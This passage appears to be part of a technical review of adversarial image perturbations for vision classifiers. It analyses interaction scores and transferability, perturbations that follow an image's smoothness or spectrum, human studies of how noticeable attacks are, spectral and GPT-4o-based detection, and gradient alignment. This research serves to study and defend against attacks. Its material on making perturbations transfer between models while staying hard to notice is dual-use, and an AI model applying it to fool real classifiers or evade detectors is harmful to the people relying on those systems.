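Photographs have too many pixels for this calculation, so they divide each image into a 16×16 grid and treat the 256 squares as the players. Even then there are 2²⁵⁶ combinations. But the average over all pairs has a much simpler form:

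$$\text{average } I_{ij}=\frac{1}{n-1}\;\underset{i}{\text{average}}\Big[\big(v(\Omega)-v(\Omega\setminus\{i\})\big)-\big(v(\{i\})-v(\emptyset)\big)\Big].$$

The first difference is what region i adds when it comes last, and the second is what it adds when it comes first. All the combinations in between cancel, so 514 evaluations of the model are enough to compute the average interaction exactly. However, strong positive and strong negative interactions can average to zero.

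The score also depends on the grid. On an image 224 pixels wide, each square is 14 pixels across, and the score excludes dependence between pixels in the same square. A coarser grid excludes more of it. The published averages also seem to omit the factor 1/(n − 1). One average is 0.93. If it included the factor, adding a typical region last would have to move the margin by about 240 units more than adding it first, which is far too much for ordinary class scores. So scores from different grids can't be compared.

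### Why repeated steps should increase interaction

For a small perturbation, the interaction between two pixels is approximately

$$I_{ab}\approx\delta_a\,H_{ab}\,\delta_b,$$

where H_ab, a second derivative of the loss, is how much a change at pixel b alters the gradient at pixel a. A one-step attack ignores this. An attack with many steps computes each new gradient after its earlier changes have taken effect, so it builds up pixels that reinforce one another. Wang and colleagues prove that the average interaction is then at least as large as for one long step, provided that the second derivatives are small and that no pixel's effect on its own gradient dominates. They checked both assumptions on small networks for CIFAR-10. The proof uses plain gradients, without the sign step or the clipping that real ℓ∞ attacks use.

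Size complicates the comparison. Suppose two pixels start with gradients of 2 and 1, and raising either pixel by one unit raises the gradient at the other by 0.5:

| Attack | Changes | ℓ2 norm | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of size 1 | 2 and 1 | 2.24 | 1.00 |
| Ten steps of size 0.1 | 2.29 and 1.49 | 2.73 | 1.70 |
| Ten steps, rescaled to the first norm | 1.88 and 1.22 | 2.24 | 1.14 |

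Most of the increase here comes from the larger perturbation. Doubling δ quadruples the interaction, so even a modest difference in size affects the comparison. To control for this, the team repeated the comparison on ImageNet photographs with perturbations of equal size, and the many-step ones still tended to have larger interactions.

Wang and colleagues link interaction to transfer through an earlier finding that many-step attacks transfer worse than single-step ones. This is the weakest step in their argument, because the difference could come from perturbation size. Chen and colleagues found little difference in transfer between most attacks at equal RMSE. Even if many-step attacks did transfer worse at equal size, something other than interaction could be the cause.

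The team claims in the abstract to prove the negative correlation, but writes "partially proved" in the conclusion. In an extended version by many of the same authors, *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) state that the earlier paper did not prove it, and offer their own proof. Their explanation is that different models may rank different classes second for the same image. A finely coordinated perturbation pushes the image towards the class the surrogate ranks second, so much of that coordination would be wasted on a target that ranks a different class second.

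### The correlation

The direct test used two ResNets and two DenseNets (another family of CNNs). Wang and colleagues computed perturbations for ImageNet validation photographs on each ResNet and tried them on both DenseNets, then did the reverse, giving eight surrogate-target pairs. They varied the norm that the attack penalised (p = 2 or p = 5) and the weight of that penalty, but stopped every attack at the same ℓ2 norm. They measured interaction on the surrogate, measured transfer as the rise in the target's margin, and report a negative Pearson correlation between the two. They do not state how many photographs they used.

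Fixing the ℓ2 norm is a strength, since it rules out the most obvious confounder. But each point in the correlation is one attack setting, averaged over all the photographs. The result is therefore about which settings transfer better, and is little help in predicting which of two individual perturbations will. Averaging also removes the scatter between images, so the correlation can be much stronger among averages than among individual perturbations.

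The strength of the attack on the surrogate is another possible confounder. To the same approximation as above, the total damage is the sum of the regions' separate effects plus the sum of their interactions. At a fixed norm, perturbations with high interaction may therefore simply be those that the attack has fitted most closely to the surrogate. This fits the team's view that interaction is a sign of overfitting, but it does not show that interaction adds anything to a simpler measure of overfitting, such as how much more damage a perturbation does to the surrogate than to a second model.

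### Penalising interaction

Wang and colleagues then tried to reduce interaction directly. At each step, their attack raises the surrogate's loss minus λ times an estimate of the average interaction. For the estimate, they draw 32 random sets B of 32 squares each and average

$$v(\Omega)-v(\Omega\setminus B)-v(B)+v(\emptyset),$$

the interaction between the squares in B and all the others. This takes 64 extra evaluations of the surrogate per step. The comparison with PGD gave both attacks 100 steps, not the same amount of computation.

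The budget was 16/255 for ℓ∞, and for ℓ2 a norm that corresponds to an RMSE of 16 levels. These are average transfer rates to seven standard ImageNet targets, for the three surrogates with complete results under both limits (AlexNet is an early CNN):

| Surrogate | ℓ∞, PGD | ℓ∞, with penalty | ℓ2, PGD | ℓ2, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 31.9% | 46.1% | 57.0% | 70.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 43.7% | 68.8% | 71.6% | 87.5% |
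| DenseNet-121 | 52.8% | 74.0% | 76.9% | 88.5% |

The gains are large, and attacks built on three other surrogate networks also improved under the ℓ∞ limit. On three defended targets, the average success rate rose from 8.6% to 22.7% with the ResNet-34 as surrogate and from 11.6% to 22.0% with the DenseNet-121. These rates may be somewhat higher than a real attacker would achieve, because the team scored each image at the step that fooled the target most often on the other images.

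The ℓ2 results are better evidence than the ℓ∞ results, because an ℓ∞ limit lets PGD make larger perturbations and the penalty might lead it to do so. The two ℓ2 attacks probably made perturbations of the same size, since such attacks usually use their whole budget, and the penalty still added 12 to 16 points.

It is less clear that lower interaction is the reason. Once the surrogate is confidently wrong, cross-entropy, the usual loss, is almost equal to the margin v(Ω). With λ = 1, the setting for ResNets, the loss and the v(Ω) in the penalty nearly cancel, so the attack maximises roughly the average of v(Ω∖B) + v(B). This optimises the perturbation to work both with an eighth of its squares missing and with only an eighth of them present. Other transfer methods average gradients over altered copies of the image, and this attack could help transfer in the same way.

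The same reading would explain why perturbations made using only the penalty, without the classification loss, still transferred moderately well, and better than random noise with the same ℓ∞ limit. The terms v(Ω) and v(Ω∖B) enter the penalty with opposite signs and largely cancel, so an attack on the penalty alone still gains by making small pieces of δ effective by themselves.

Two older methods also reduce interaction, according to the team's measurements. SGM, the skip gradient method, gives more weight to gradients that pass through a network's shortcut connections, and VR, the variance-reduced attack, averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. The team reports their interactions and transfer rates separately. Side by side, with transfer averaged over the standard targets other than the surrogate, they are:

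| Surrogate | PGD | SGM | VR | PGD with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 0.42; 43.7% | −0.01; 74.1% | 0.10; 70.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-152 | 0.93; 39.3% | 0.04; 72.3% | 0.27; 72.5% | 61.4% |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.91; 52.8% | 0.40; 77.2% | 0.24; 82.6% | 74.0% |
| DenseNet-201 | 0.78; 51.3% | 0.31; 79.3% | 0.14; 80.1% | 69.0% |

For three of the four surrogates, the attack with the lower interaction transfers better, even though that attack is SGM on the ResNet-34 and VR on the two DenseNets. The two attacks nearly tie on the ResNet-152. These results are decent support for the hypothesis, although the attacks may have differed in RMSE.

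Interaction scores are much less informative about transfer when compared across surrogates. SGM on the DenseNet-121 and PGD on the ResNet-34 have nearly the same interaction, 0.40 and 0.42, but their transfer rates are 77% and 44%. The penalised attack also casts some doubt on the claim that interaction is the essential cause, because it targets interaction directly yet transfers less well than SGM and VR from all four surrogates. However, the team does not report the penalised attack's average interaction alongside the others, so the penalty may have reduced interaction less than SGM and VR do.

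Adding the penalty to SGM improved most results but not all: from the DenseNet-121 to the DenseNet-201, success fell from 98.5% to 94.3%.

### Regions that matter and pixels that work together

*Interpreting Attributions and Interactions of Adversarial Attacks*, from the same research group, uses Shapley values to measure how much each region of an image helps an attack succeed with a small perturbation. It divides the image into an 8×8 grid and runs a new attack for each sampled combination of squares, changing only those squares. The "reward" is the norm of the perturbation that the attack needs, so a square matters if the attack needs a much larger perturbation without it. Because no attack is possible with every square forbidden, the method adds a narrow border around the image that the attack may always change.

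The team used a version of IoU, in which identical maps score 1, to compare ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. Across three networks and four datasets, the maps of important regions scored 0.68 to 0.76, while the maps of where the perturbations were largest scored 0.47 to 0.67. On one portrait, the ℓ∞ perturbation covered the whole picture evenly, but its important squares were mostly on the face, so a perturbation can be spread evenly and still have a very uneven effect. However, each score is an average over ten images, and two unrelated maps with values spread evenly between 0 and 1 would score about 0.5.

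To find groups of interacting pixels, the team starts with 4×4-pixel blocks and repeatedly merges sets of four neighbours whose interaction is strong, whether positive or negative, into larger components. The interaction index used here is the Shapley value of the group as a single player minus the sum of its members' Shapley values as separate players. It is always zero for a group containing every pixel, because the Shapley values add up to the same total damage either way. Its values are not comparable with those of the pairwise index, which is defined differently.

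Computing exact values is again infeasible, so the method splits each pixel's change into many small equal parts and averages gradients over random subsets of them. The computation required grows in proportion to each of the numbers of pixels, parts and samples. Using fewer samples makes the scores noisier, and noise near the merging threshold can change which blocks the method merges.

The components did not follow recognisable parts of the picture. One covered a woman's neck, some of her hair and areas with no obvious meaning. Foreground components made up 56% to 69% of the total in standard networks and 79% to 90% in adversarially trained ones. The components of adversarially trained networks were also more likely to work mainly by lowering the true class's score than by raising the target class's score. None of these experiments tested transfer.

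### Later work

Related work classifies interactions by order, the number of other regions already perturbed when a pair is tested. *Towards a Unified Game-Theoretic View of Adversarial Perturbations and Robustness* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports that attacks fool networks mainly through high-order interactions. Zhang and colleagues add that these transfer less well than low-order ones. They also claim that twelve methods of improving transfer, including the use of an adversarially trained surrogate, all reduce interaction. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) compared 36 architectures and found that adversarially trained surrogates produce perturbations that transfer better. This agrees with the theory, but differences in frequency content or RMSE could produce the same result.

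Other recent papers apply Shapley values to single pixels or data points. *Adversarial Evasion Attacks on Computer Vision using SHAP Values* (2026) makes larger changes to pixels that have more influence on the model's answer. *Explainable Deep Learning Based Adversarial Defense for Automatic Modulation Classification* (2025) computes Shapley values for points in a radio signal. It finds that the values fall as the attack's budget grows, which is another sign that such scores depend on attack strength.

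A brief search found no work from 2025 or 2026 that replicates or directly criticizes the interaction result. The negative correlation remains a 2021 finding on four related CNNs, and the main attempts to extend it come from overlapping groups of authors.

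## What does structure say about whether a perturbation is noticed?

Stealth can mean that people don't notice a perturbation or that software doesn't detect it. People notice a change only if it exceeds their visual threshold. A detector can add up faint traces over thousands of pixels, but it finds only the kinds of trace it was designed or trained to find. A perturbation can therefore be invisible to people but detectable by software, or the reverse.

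Whether a perturbation is noticed also depends on whether the viewer has a clean copy of the image. *Smooth Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues, 2019) points out that the perturbation is always visible to anyone who has both images and subtracts one from the other. Ordinary viewers have only the perturbed image, but the usual visibility scores all require both.

### What the usual scores measure

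PSNR is the RMSE on a logarithmic scale, so it ignores structure completely. SSIM compares the two images in small windows:

$$\text{SSIM}=\left(1-\frac{\mu_\delta^2}{\mu^2+\mu_*^2+C_1}\right)\left(1-\frac{\sigma_\delta^2}{\sigma^2+\sigma_*^2+C_2}\right).$$

Here μ is the mean in the window and σ² the variance. Symbols without a subscript belong to the clean image, those with a star to the adversarial image and those with δ to the perturbation. The constants are usually about 6.5 and 58.5 on the 0–255 scale. Three changes with an RMSE of 8 levels show how the two scores differ:

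| Change | Patch beneath it | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random grain | Flat | 30.1 dB | 0.48 |
| Random grain | Texture with a standard deviation of 40 levels | 30.1 dB | 0.98 |
| Uniform brightening | Flat, with a mean of 120 levels | 30.1 dB | 0.998 |

LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) passes both images through a neural network and compares the activations at several layers. Its developers weighted the activations to match people's judgements about which of two distorted patches looks closer to an original. A lower score means the images are more similar. But attacks are designed to disturb activations, so LPIPS might exaggerate how visible an adversarial perturbation is to people.

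### Frequency and texture

People see faint patterns best when a few light–dark cycles fit into one degree of the visual field, and less well when the patterns are finer or broader. A plot of this sensitivity against spatial frequency is called a contrast sensitivity function.

The frequency that reaches the eye depends on how large the image appears. A 224-pixel photograph might be 6 cm wide on a monitor and span about 5.7 degrees from 60 cm away. The finest vertical stripes it can hold, at 112 cycles per image, then appear at about 20 cycles per degree, where vision is relatively poor. A pattern with 20 cycles per image appears at 3.5 cycles per degree, close to where vision is most sensitive. If the viewer enlarges the photograph to 24 cm, the finest stripes drop to about 5 cycles per degree and become much easier to see.

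Smoothing a perturbation can make it easier to notice, because it can move energy from fine grain that the eye barely resolves to blotches that it sees well. Only very gradual shading falls below the range of frequencies to which the eye is most sensitive.

The image itself can also hide a change. Noise that would stand out against a clear sky can disappear in grass, especially if the noise and the grass have similar frequencies and directions. Vision researchers call this masking. SSIM roughly approximates it, because the same noise lowers the score less where the original varies more, but it doesn't model the eye's sensitivity to frequency.

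### Following the image's smoothness

Zhang and colleagues designed a perturbation that is smooth where the photograph is smooth, but may be noisy in textured areas and change sharply at edges. They give each pair of neighbouring pixels a weight w, which is large if the pixels have similar colours. Apart from a normalisation, they turn a raw perturbation z into a smoothed one, r, by minimising

$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}\,(r_i-r_j)^2+(1-\alpha)\sum_i(r_i-z_i)^2 .$$

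The first sum penalises differences between similar neighbours, and the second keeps r close to z. Suppose a row has two sky pixels followed by two roof pixels, with weights of 1 within each surface and 0 across the edge. With α = 0.95, the raw perturbation (8, 0, 0, −8) becomes (4.1, 3.9, −3.9, −4.1). The smoothed perturbation is almost even on each surface and changes sharply at the edge, as the photograph does. An ordinary blur would have spread the change across the edge.

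Zhang and colleagues added this step to the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that works. Against an Inception-v3 network on ImageNet, the attack succeeded 99% of the time with or without the step, but adding it reduced the average ℓ2 norm from 4.91 to 3.00. This surprised them, because they expected an extra constraint to worsen the results.

The smoothing rule probably led to smaller perturbations because the original search had stopped at perturbations well above the minimum size. An ℓ2 version of PGD needed a norm of only 1.80 on the same network. The rule does not exclude any perturbation, because it is an invertible transformation and every r can be produced from some raw z. It changes the path of the search by making rough patterns hard to reach. On the two sky pixels, for example, grain of +4 and −4 levels would need a raw perturbation of +156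 and −156.

The team judged visibility with a magnifier they built, not with a panel of viewers. The magnifier subtracts a local average from the image and divides the remainder by a measure of contrast. It revealed the noise patterns of several common attacks, while the example from the smoothed Carlini–Wagner attack still looked clean. But that attack's perturbations were also tiny. Their norm of 3.00 on 299-pixel colour images is an RMSE of about 1.5 levels, compared with about 12 for the momentum attacks that transfer well.

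Making the perturbation follow the image's smoothness did not help transfer. Against Inception-v3 with an edge-preserving blur applied to its input, PGD succeeded 100% of the time and its smoothed version 95%, at almost the same average norm (5.14 and 5.13). Against an adversarially trained Inception-v3, at norms just above 10, PGD succeeded 12% of the time and the smoothed version 1%.

### Following the image's spectrum

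Input-frequency adaptive adversarial perturbation (IFAP), which Yoshida and Okuda published in IEEE Access in December 2025, fits the perturbation to each image's frequency content. According to Doshisha University's *Stress-Testing AI Vision Systems* (2026), IFAP computes a perturbation from the model's gradients and then shapes the perturbation's DCT coefficients to follow the image's spectral envelope, the outline of its spectrum. Earlier methods applied the same frequency mask to every image.

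The two researchers also introduced a score called frequency cosine similarity, which measures how closely the shape of the perturbation's spectral profile matches the image's. The cosine similarity of two profiles a and b is

$$\frac{\sum_k a_k b_k}{\sqrt{\sum_k a_k^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k b_k^2}},$$

which is 1 when they have the same shape, whatever their sizes. Suppose a photograph has strengths of 8, 4, 2 and 1 in four bands, from coarse to fine:

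| Perturbation | Strength in the four bands | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Same shape as the image | 8, 4, 2, 1 | 1 |
| Finest band three times too strong | 8, 4, 2, 3 | 0.98 |
| Coarsest band only | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.87 |
| Equal in all bands | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.81 |
| Finest band only | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.11 |

The strongest bands dominate the similarity score, and in photographs these are the coarse ones. A high score therefore shows mainly that the perturbation is low-frequency. Excess fine grain, which people tend to associate with adversarial noise, hardly lowers the score. Using energies instead of strengths makes the imbalance worse, and the perturbation with only the coarsest band then scores 0.97.

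The experiments covered house numbers, everyday objects, and textures such as terrain and fabric. Doshisha University reports that IFAP's images were closer to the originals in structure and texture than those of existing methods, that they fooled a wide range of architectures, and that JPEG compression and blurring removed the perturbations less easily. The announcement gives no figures and does not mention human viewers. A high score for frequency cosine similarity would not be independent evidence of naturalness, because IFAP imposes the match that the score measures.

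Matching the spectrum of a whole photograph also doesn't determine where in the image the perturbation's energy goes. If a zebra stands in front of a plain wall, the photograph has a lot of energy at the frequency of the stripes. A perturbation with the same spectrum could put that energy on the wall, where nothing masks it. Zhang and colleagues' method avoids this problem because it works from neighbouring pixels.

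### What viewers notice

Shaar and colleagues tested their latent-space attack, LTA, on eight people. Participants saw one image at a time and said whether it was original or modified. The set contained 50 clean images and 50 from each of four attacks. The table compares their answers with the average image scores when the surrogate was a ResNet-50:

| Images | Judged original | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS |
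|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 91.5% | – | – | – |
| DiffAttack | 57.0% | 23.3 dB | 0.76 | 0.12 |
| GI-FGSM | 19.2% | 25.9 dB | 0.72 | 0.32 |
| LTA | 19.0% | 22.3 dB | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| P2FA | 11.5% | 26.9 dB | 0.76 | 0.23 |

PSNR poorly predicts which of the four attacks participants noticed. P2FA has the best PSNR, but participants noticed it most often. DiffAttack, which alters images with a diffusion model (an image generator that works by removing noise), went unnoticed far more often than P2FA, even though its RMSE is about 17 levels and P2FA's is 11.5. SSIM does not distinguish between these two attacks. LPIPS correctly gives DiffAttack the best score, but it scores GI-FGSM much worse than LTA, although participants noticed both equally often.

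LTA's smooth, low-frequency perturbations were no harder to notice than GI-FGSM's grainier ones, but LTA's were also larger. Some of what participants saw may have come from the autoencoder, which alters every image even without an attack. The study could have measured this effect by also showing participants images that had only been through the autoencoder.

Shaar and colleagues give 50% as the chance level, but the 91.5% for clean images is a better benchmark for DiffAttack because an attack that nobody could see would match it. DiffAttack falls well short of that figure. The team describes the study as a directional signal because it was so small.

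*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger study, with ratings from 346 people. It covers six unrestricted attacks, which have no limit on the norm of δ in pixels. Three change colours and three use diffusion models. Each participant passed tests of colour vision and comprehension, then rated 50 real and 50 attacked images from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real).

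An ordinary significance test can't show that an attack is invisible, because failing to find a difference may only mean that there were too few ratings. Fazlija and colleagues therefore used an equivalence test, which an attack passes only if the data show that the average ratings of real and attacked images differ by less than 0.2 points. All six attacks failed:

| Attack | Rating of attacked images | Rating of real images | Gap | Error rate of four other models |
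|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP (diffusion) | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 | 12% |
| ACA (diffusion) | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 | 68% |
| SemAdv (colour) | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 | 5% |
| DiffAttack (diffusion) | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 | 36% |
| cAdv (colour) | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 | 18% |
| NCF (colour) | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 | 17% |

Gaps of 1.1 to 2.7 points on a four-point range leave little doubt that people can see a difference, although failing an equivalence test does not by itself prove it. Ratings of real images also fell when the attacked images were more convincing. People who had seen AdvPP's images became less sure about the real ones, so the gap between the two ratings is a better measure than the rating of attacked images alone.

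DiffAttack did far worse in Fazlija and colleagues' study than in Shaar and colleagues' study. This may be because Fazlija and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained ResNet-50, which probably forces larger changes than the standard surrogates that Shaar and colleagues used. Fazlija's participants had also just practised on obviously modified images and may have been more alert. One rating is not enough to judge how noticeable an attack is, because that depends on the model it has to fool.

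### Do the scores agree with viewers?

Fazlija and colleagues compared the average human rating of each attacked image with 15 scores that compare the image with its clean original, including PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS. No score tracked the ratings across all six attacks. TOPIQ, a learned quality score, was the most consistent. Its rank correlation with the ratings was 0.46 for SemAdv, 0.27 for DiffAttack and close to zero for cAdv. SSIM's correlation for SemAdv was 0.07.

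Some of this weakness comes from noise in the ratings. NCF's images received fewer than two ratings each on average, so an image's average was often one person's rating. But AdvPP's images had about ten ratings each, and the best of the 15 scores was still only 0.10.

Another cause is that the scores measure distance from the original, but participants did not see the original and the attacked version side by side. ACA produces a largely new picture that only vaguely resembles its source, so the result could look natural and still have a very low PSNR.

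Fazlija and colleagues also used the Fréchet distance, which compares collections of images by the average and spread of their features. NCF scored best on this measure, although people found its images the least convincing. The number of images probably distorts this result, because the distance tends to be larger for small collections. NCF contributed about 2,700 successful images and had the lowest distance, 147, while AdvPP contributed about 240 and had the highest, 1,865. Except for cAdv, the more images an attack contributed, the lower its distance was.

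### Is there a trade-off with transfer?

An attacker who wants a perturbation to transfer might have to make it more visible. Zhao and colleagues saw this trade-off across their 23 transfer attacks. It also appeared when Shaar and colleagues raised the standard deviation of LTA's smoothing from 0.3 to 1.2, which improved LPIPS but lowered average success from 97.8% to 82.3%.

Fazlija and colleagues looked for the trade-off among images from the same attack. They tried each image on four standard classifiers, counted how many it fooled and correlated the count with the image's human rating. The rank correlations ranged from −0.16 for DiffAttack to 0.08 for cAdv. The averages for each attack show no clear pattern either. ACA fooled the other models most often and was the second hardest to notice.

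They conclude that fooling several models and fooling people are largely separate goals, but the data support a weaker claim. Having few ratings per image and little variation in transfer both push the correlations towards zero. For SemAdv, 92% of the images fooled none of the four classifiers, so transfer barely varied. DiffAttack had the most even spread of outcomes, and its images that fooled more models did look slightly less real.

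Perturbation size may explain why the two sets of results differ, because a larger RMSE can make a perturbation both more transferable and more visible. Comparing images within one attack removes the differences between attack settings, and those differences may cause most of the trade-off.

Fazlija and colleagues tested GA-DMI-FSA in a further study with 50 participants. This attack computes its perturbations on several surrogates and picks the smallest budget that works on a separate set of models. Its gap of 1.01 points was the smallest of the seven, but only 3.6% of its images fooled the adversarially trained target.

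### The medical-imaging correlations

Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, report an even stronger separation between distortion and success. They tested 3,500 combinations of dataset, surrogate, target, attack and budget on images of tissue, skin, retinas and chests. They used four CNNs and three transformers, with ℓ∞ budgets from 2/255 to 32/255.

The distortion measures were strongly correlated with one another, with SSIM at 0.87 with PSNR and −0.96 with the ℓ2 norm. The attack success rate was nearly uncorrelated with all three, at −0.11 with SSIM, −0.04 with PSNR and 0.03 with the ℓ2 norm. Curl and colleagues conclude that the success rate alone is not enough to judge an attack.

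But we probably can't infer much about properly trained medical classifiers from the near-zero correlations. The team used networks trained on ImageNet and did not train them further on the medical images. A network that has never learned to tell seven kinds of skin lesion apart will misclassify most of them even without an attack. Random guessing would be wrong 86% of the time. The team counts every misclassified image as a successful attack, so the success rate starts high and has little room to rise.

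The results fit this explanation. As the budget grew sixteenfold, the success rate stayed between 75.5% and 79.0% for transfer between CNNs and between 91.4% and 92.8% for transfer between transformers. On trained ImageNet classifiers, by contrast, Chen and colleagues found that larger ℓ2 norms improved transfer.

Part of the agreement among the distortion measures also follows from their definitions. For images of one size, PSNR is a function of the ℓ2 norm, so their rank correlation is −1.00. The 3,500 combinations contain at most 980 different sets of perturbed images, because the team tried each set on three or four targets.

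### Detection from the spectrum

A spectral detector checks whether the spectrum of the whole image looks unusual. Even a weak perturbation can stand out at high frequencies, where photographs have little energy.

A rough calculation shows how this depends on the attack. Take a 224-pixel photograph whose brightness has a standard deviation of 60 levels and whose power falls as 1/r², and add a perturbation with an RMSE of 12. If the perturbation's waves have no fixed relation to the photograph's, power rises on average by:

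| Perturbation's spectrum | At 10 cycles per image | At 30 cycles | At 100 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.3% | 2.4% | 26% |
| Flat up to 30 cycles, nothing above | 5% | 42% | 0% |
| Same shape as the photograph's | 4% | 4% | 4% |

A check of the highest frequencies could detect the perturbation with a flat spectrum but would miss the low-frequency one, which leaves a step in the middle of the spectrum. A perturbation with the photograph's own spectrum changes the overall power but not the spectrum's shape, as a slight increase in contrast would, so a defender would need more than spectral shape to detect it.

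Even the flat case is difficult because the spectra of natural photographs vary. If one photograph's power falls as 1/r^1.9 instead of 1/r², its power at 100 cycles is 26% higher relative to its power at 10 cycles. A single threshold would therefore misclassify some sharp photographs as attacked. A classifier trained on complete spectra, like the one in *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain*, can use many coefficients at once, but it also learns features specific to the attacks in its training set.

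Those tendencies can be distinctive, since Zhao and colleagues' classifier could often identify which attack had produced an image. But it was trained on examples of every candidate attack, so the result does not show how well a detector would work on an unfamiliar one.

Fazlija and colleagues tested a detector that needs no examples of attacks. They gave GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI that accepts images, much the same instructions as their human participants and asked it to rate one image at a time. It rated 96% of real images as real, and correctly flagged these shares of the attacked ones:

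| NCF | cAdv | SemAdv | DiffAttack | ACA | AdvPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 89% | 89% | 61% | 29% |

GPT-4o most often missed images from AdvPP and ACA, the two attacks that people also found most convincing. It judged the images by their appearance, so its results don't show whether spectral statistics would have detected the ones it missed.

A detector's false alarms matter as much as its misses. GPT-4o failed to recognise about 4% of real images as real. At that rate, if one image in a thousand were adversarial and the detector caught 90% of those, it would raise about 47 false alarms for every adversarial image it caught.

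## Can these measures predict transfer?

No measure computed from δ alone can settle whether a perturbation will fool a given target, because the answer also depends on the target. For small perturbations, we can work out exactly what such a measure leaves out by applying the earlier first-order approximation to the target instead of the surrogate. If h is the gradient of the target's loss with respect to the image, then

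$$L_f(x+\delta)-L_f(x)\;\approx\;\sum_{m,n}h_{m,n}\,\delta_{m,n}\;=\;\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{u,v}|\hat h_{u,v}|\,|\hat\delta_{u,v}|\cos(\theta_{u,v}-\varphi_{u,v}).$$

At each frequency, θ is the phase of the gradient's wave and φ is the phase of the wave in the perturbation δ. If the two waves are half a cycle out of step, the wave in δ lowers the loss.

The power spectrum of δ gives |δ̂| but not φ, and it contains no information about the target. If we also knew |ĥ|, we could set every cosine to 1 and get an upper limit on the rise in loss. If h and δ have no frequencies in common, that limit is zero, which rules out a first-order effect. Otherwise we learn little from it. If both spectra are flat and the phases are random, the typical effect on a 224×224 channel is 1/224 of the limit, and it is as likely to lower the loss as to raise it.

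### Same structure, opposite effect

The simplest counterexample is −δ, the same perturbation with every sign reversed. It has the same norms, power spectrum, spectral entropy, coverage, sparsity and smoothness as δ, but the opposite first-order effect. Suppose the target's gradient on a row of four pixels is (3, 1, −1, −3):

| Perturbation | First-order change in the target's loss |
|---|---|
| (2, 2, −2, −2) | +16 |
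| (−2, 2, 2, −2) | 0 |
| (−2, −2, 2, 2) | −16 |

Shifting the first perturbation forward by one pixel, with the last value wrapping around to the front, gives the perturbation with no effect. All three have the same power spectrum.

The interaction index of Wang and colleagues uses a model as well as δ, but it has much the same limitation. For small perturbations, the interaction between two pixels is proportional to the product of their changes, which stays the same when both signs flip. So −δ has about the same interaction score as δ, even though −δ makes the surrogate more confident in the right answer.

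In practice, nobody attacks with −δ. Gradient attacks choose the signs that raise the surrogate's loss, and among perturbations made this way a structural measure could still be informative. To see when, extend the earlier example with two frequency bands to any number of bands b. The rise in the target's loss is

$$\sum_b \|\delta_b\|_2\,\|h_b\|_2\,c_b,$$

where c_b is the cosine between δ and the target's gradient within the band. The power spectrum gives ‖δ_b‖. It can predict transfer only if the other two factors stay roughly the same from one image and target to the next. They apparently do not stay the same between standard and defended targets, since Sharma and colleagues found that low-frequency perturbations helped only against the defended ones.

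### Where the first-order argument stops holding

The approximation ignores curvature. The next term in the expansion is ½δᵀHδ, where H contains the second derivatives of the target's loss, and this term is the same for δ and −δ. For large perturbations it can dominate, and then both δ and −δ can raise the loss, as with a checkerboard strong enough to obscure the image.

With three or more classes, both δ and −δ can cause a misclassification even if every class score is linear, because δ may push the image towards one wrong class and −δ towards another.

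Confident predictions can also make the first-order estimate of the rise in loss far too small. Suppose a two-class model scores the true class 10 points above the other, and a perturbation reduces that lead by 15 points, so the model errs. The cross-entropy loss is almost flat at the starting point, so the estimated rise is about 0.0007, while the actual rise is about 5. Using the difference between the two scores in place of the loss avoids this problem.

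### Measures that include the target

If the missing information is in the target, the obvious remedy is to measure the target too. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, start from the same approximation. If the perturbation is εg/‖g‖₂, the best small ℓ2 step against a surrogate with gradient g, the target's loss rises by

$$\varepsilon\,\|h\|_2\,R,\qquad R=\frac{g^{\top}h}{\|g\|_2\,\|h\|_2}.$$

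An attacker with full access to the target could achieve a rise of ε‖h‖₂. The gradient alignment R is the fraction of that rise that a transferred perturbation achieves, and it equals the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. R is 0.89, 0 and −0.89 when the surrogate's gradient points along the first, second and third perturbations in the four-pixel table, respectively.

Under an ℓ∞ budget, the corresponding fraction depends on how often the two gradients have the same sign, with each entry weighted by the size of the target's gradient. If the signs agree on 55% of the weight and disagree on 45%, the transferred step achieves 10% of the full-access effect.

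Demontis and colleagues tested this on classifiers that tell handwritten 8s from 9s. They trained a small neural network and four simpler kinds of classifier, each in a more complex and a less complex version, and used separate images for the surrogates and the targets. They divided each target's error under the transferred attack by its error under a full-access attack. At an ℓ2 budget of 1, an RMSE of about 9 brightness levels, this ratio was significantly correlated with gradient alignment. Experiments on Android malware detectors confirmed the main findings.

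R is a better-founded predictor of transfer than any structural measure, but the evidence comes from small two-class models. The correlation compares pairs of models after averaging over test images, so it helps to choose a surrogate for a given target but not to choose between two perturbations. An evaluator who has both models can compute R with much less computation than running the attack would take, but an attacker without access to the target can't compute it. R is also only a relative measure, so a target with a small gradient may withstand even a well-aligned perturbation.

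One of their other measures needs only the surrogate. They retrained it on ten different samples of data and recorded how much its loss at the same image varied. The loss varied less for simpler, more strongly regularised surrogates, whose perturbations also transferred better. The measure describes the surrogate rather than δ, and it is meaningful only for comparing surrogates of the same kind.

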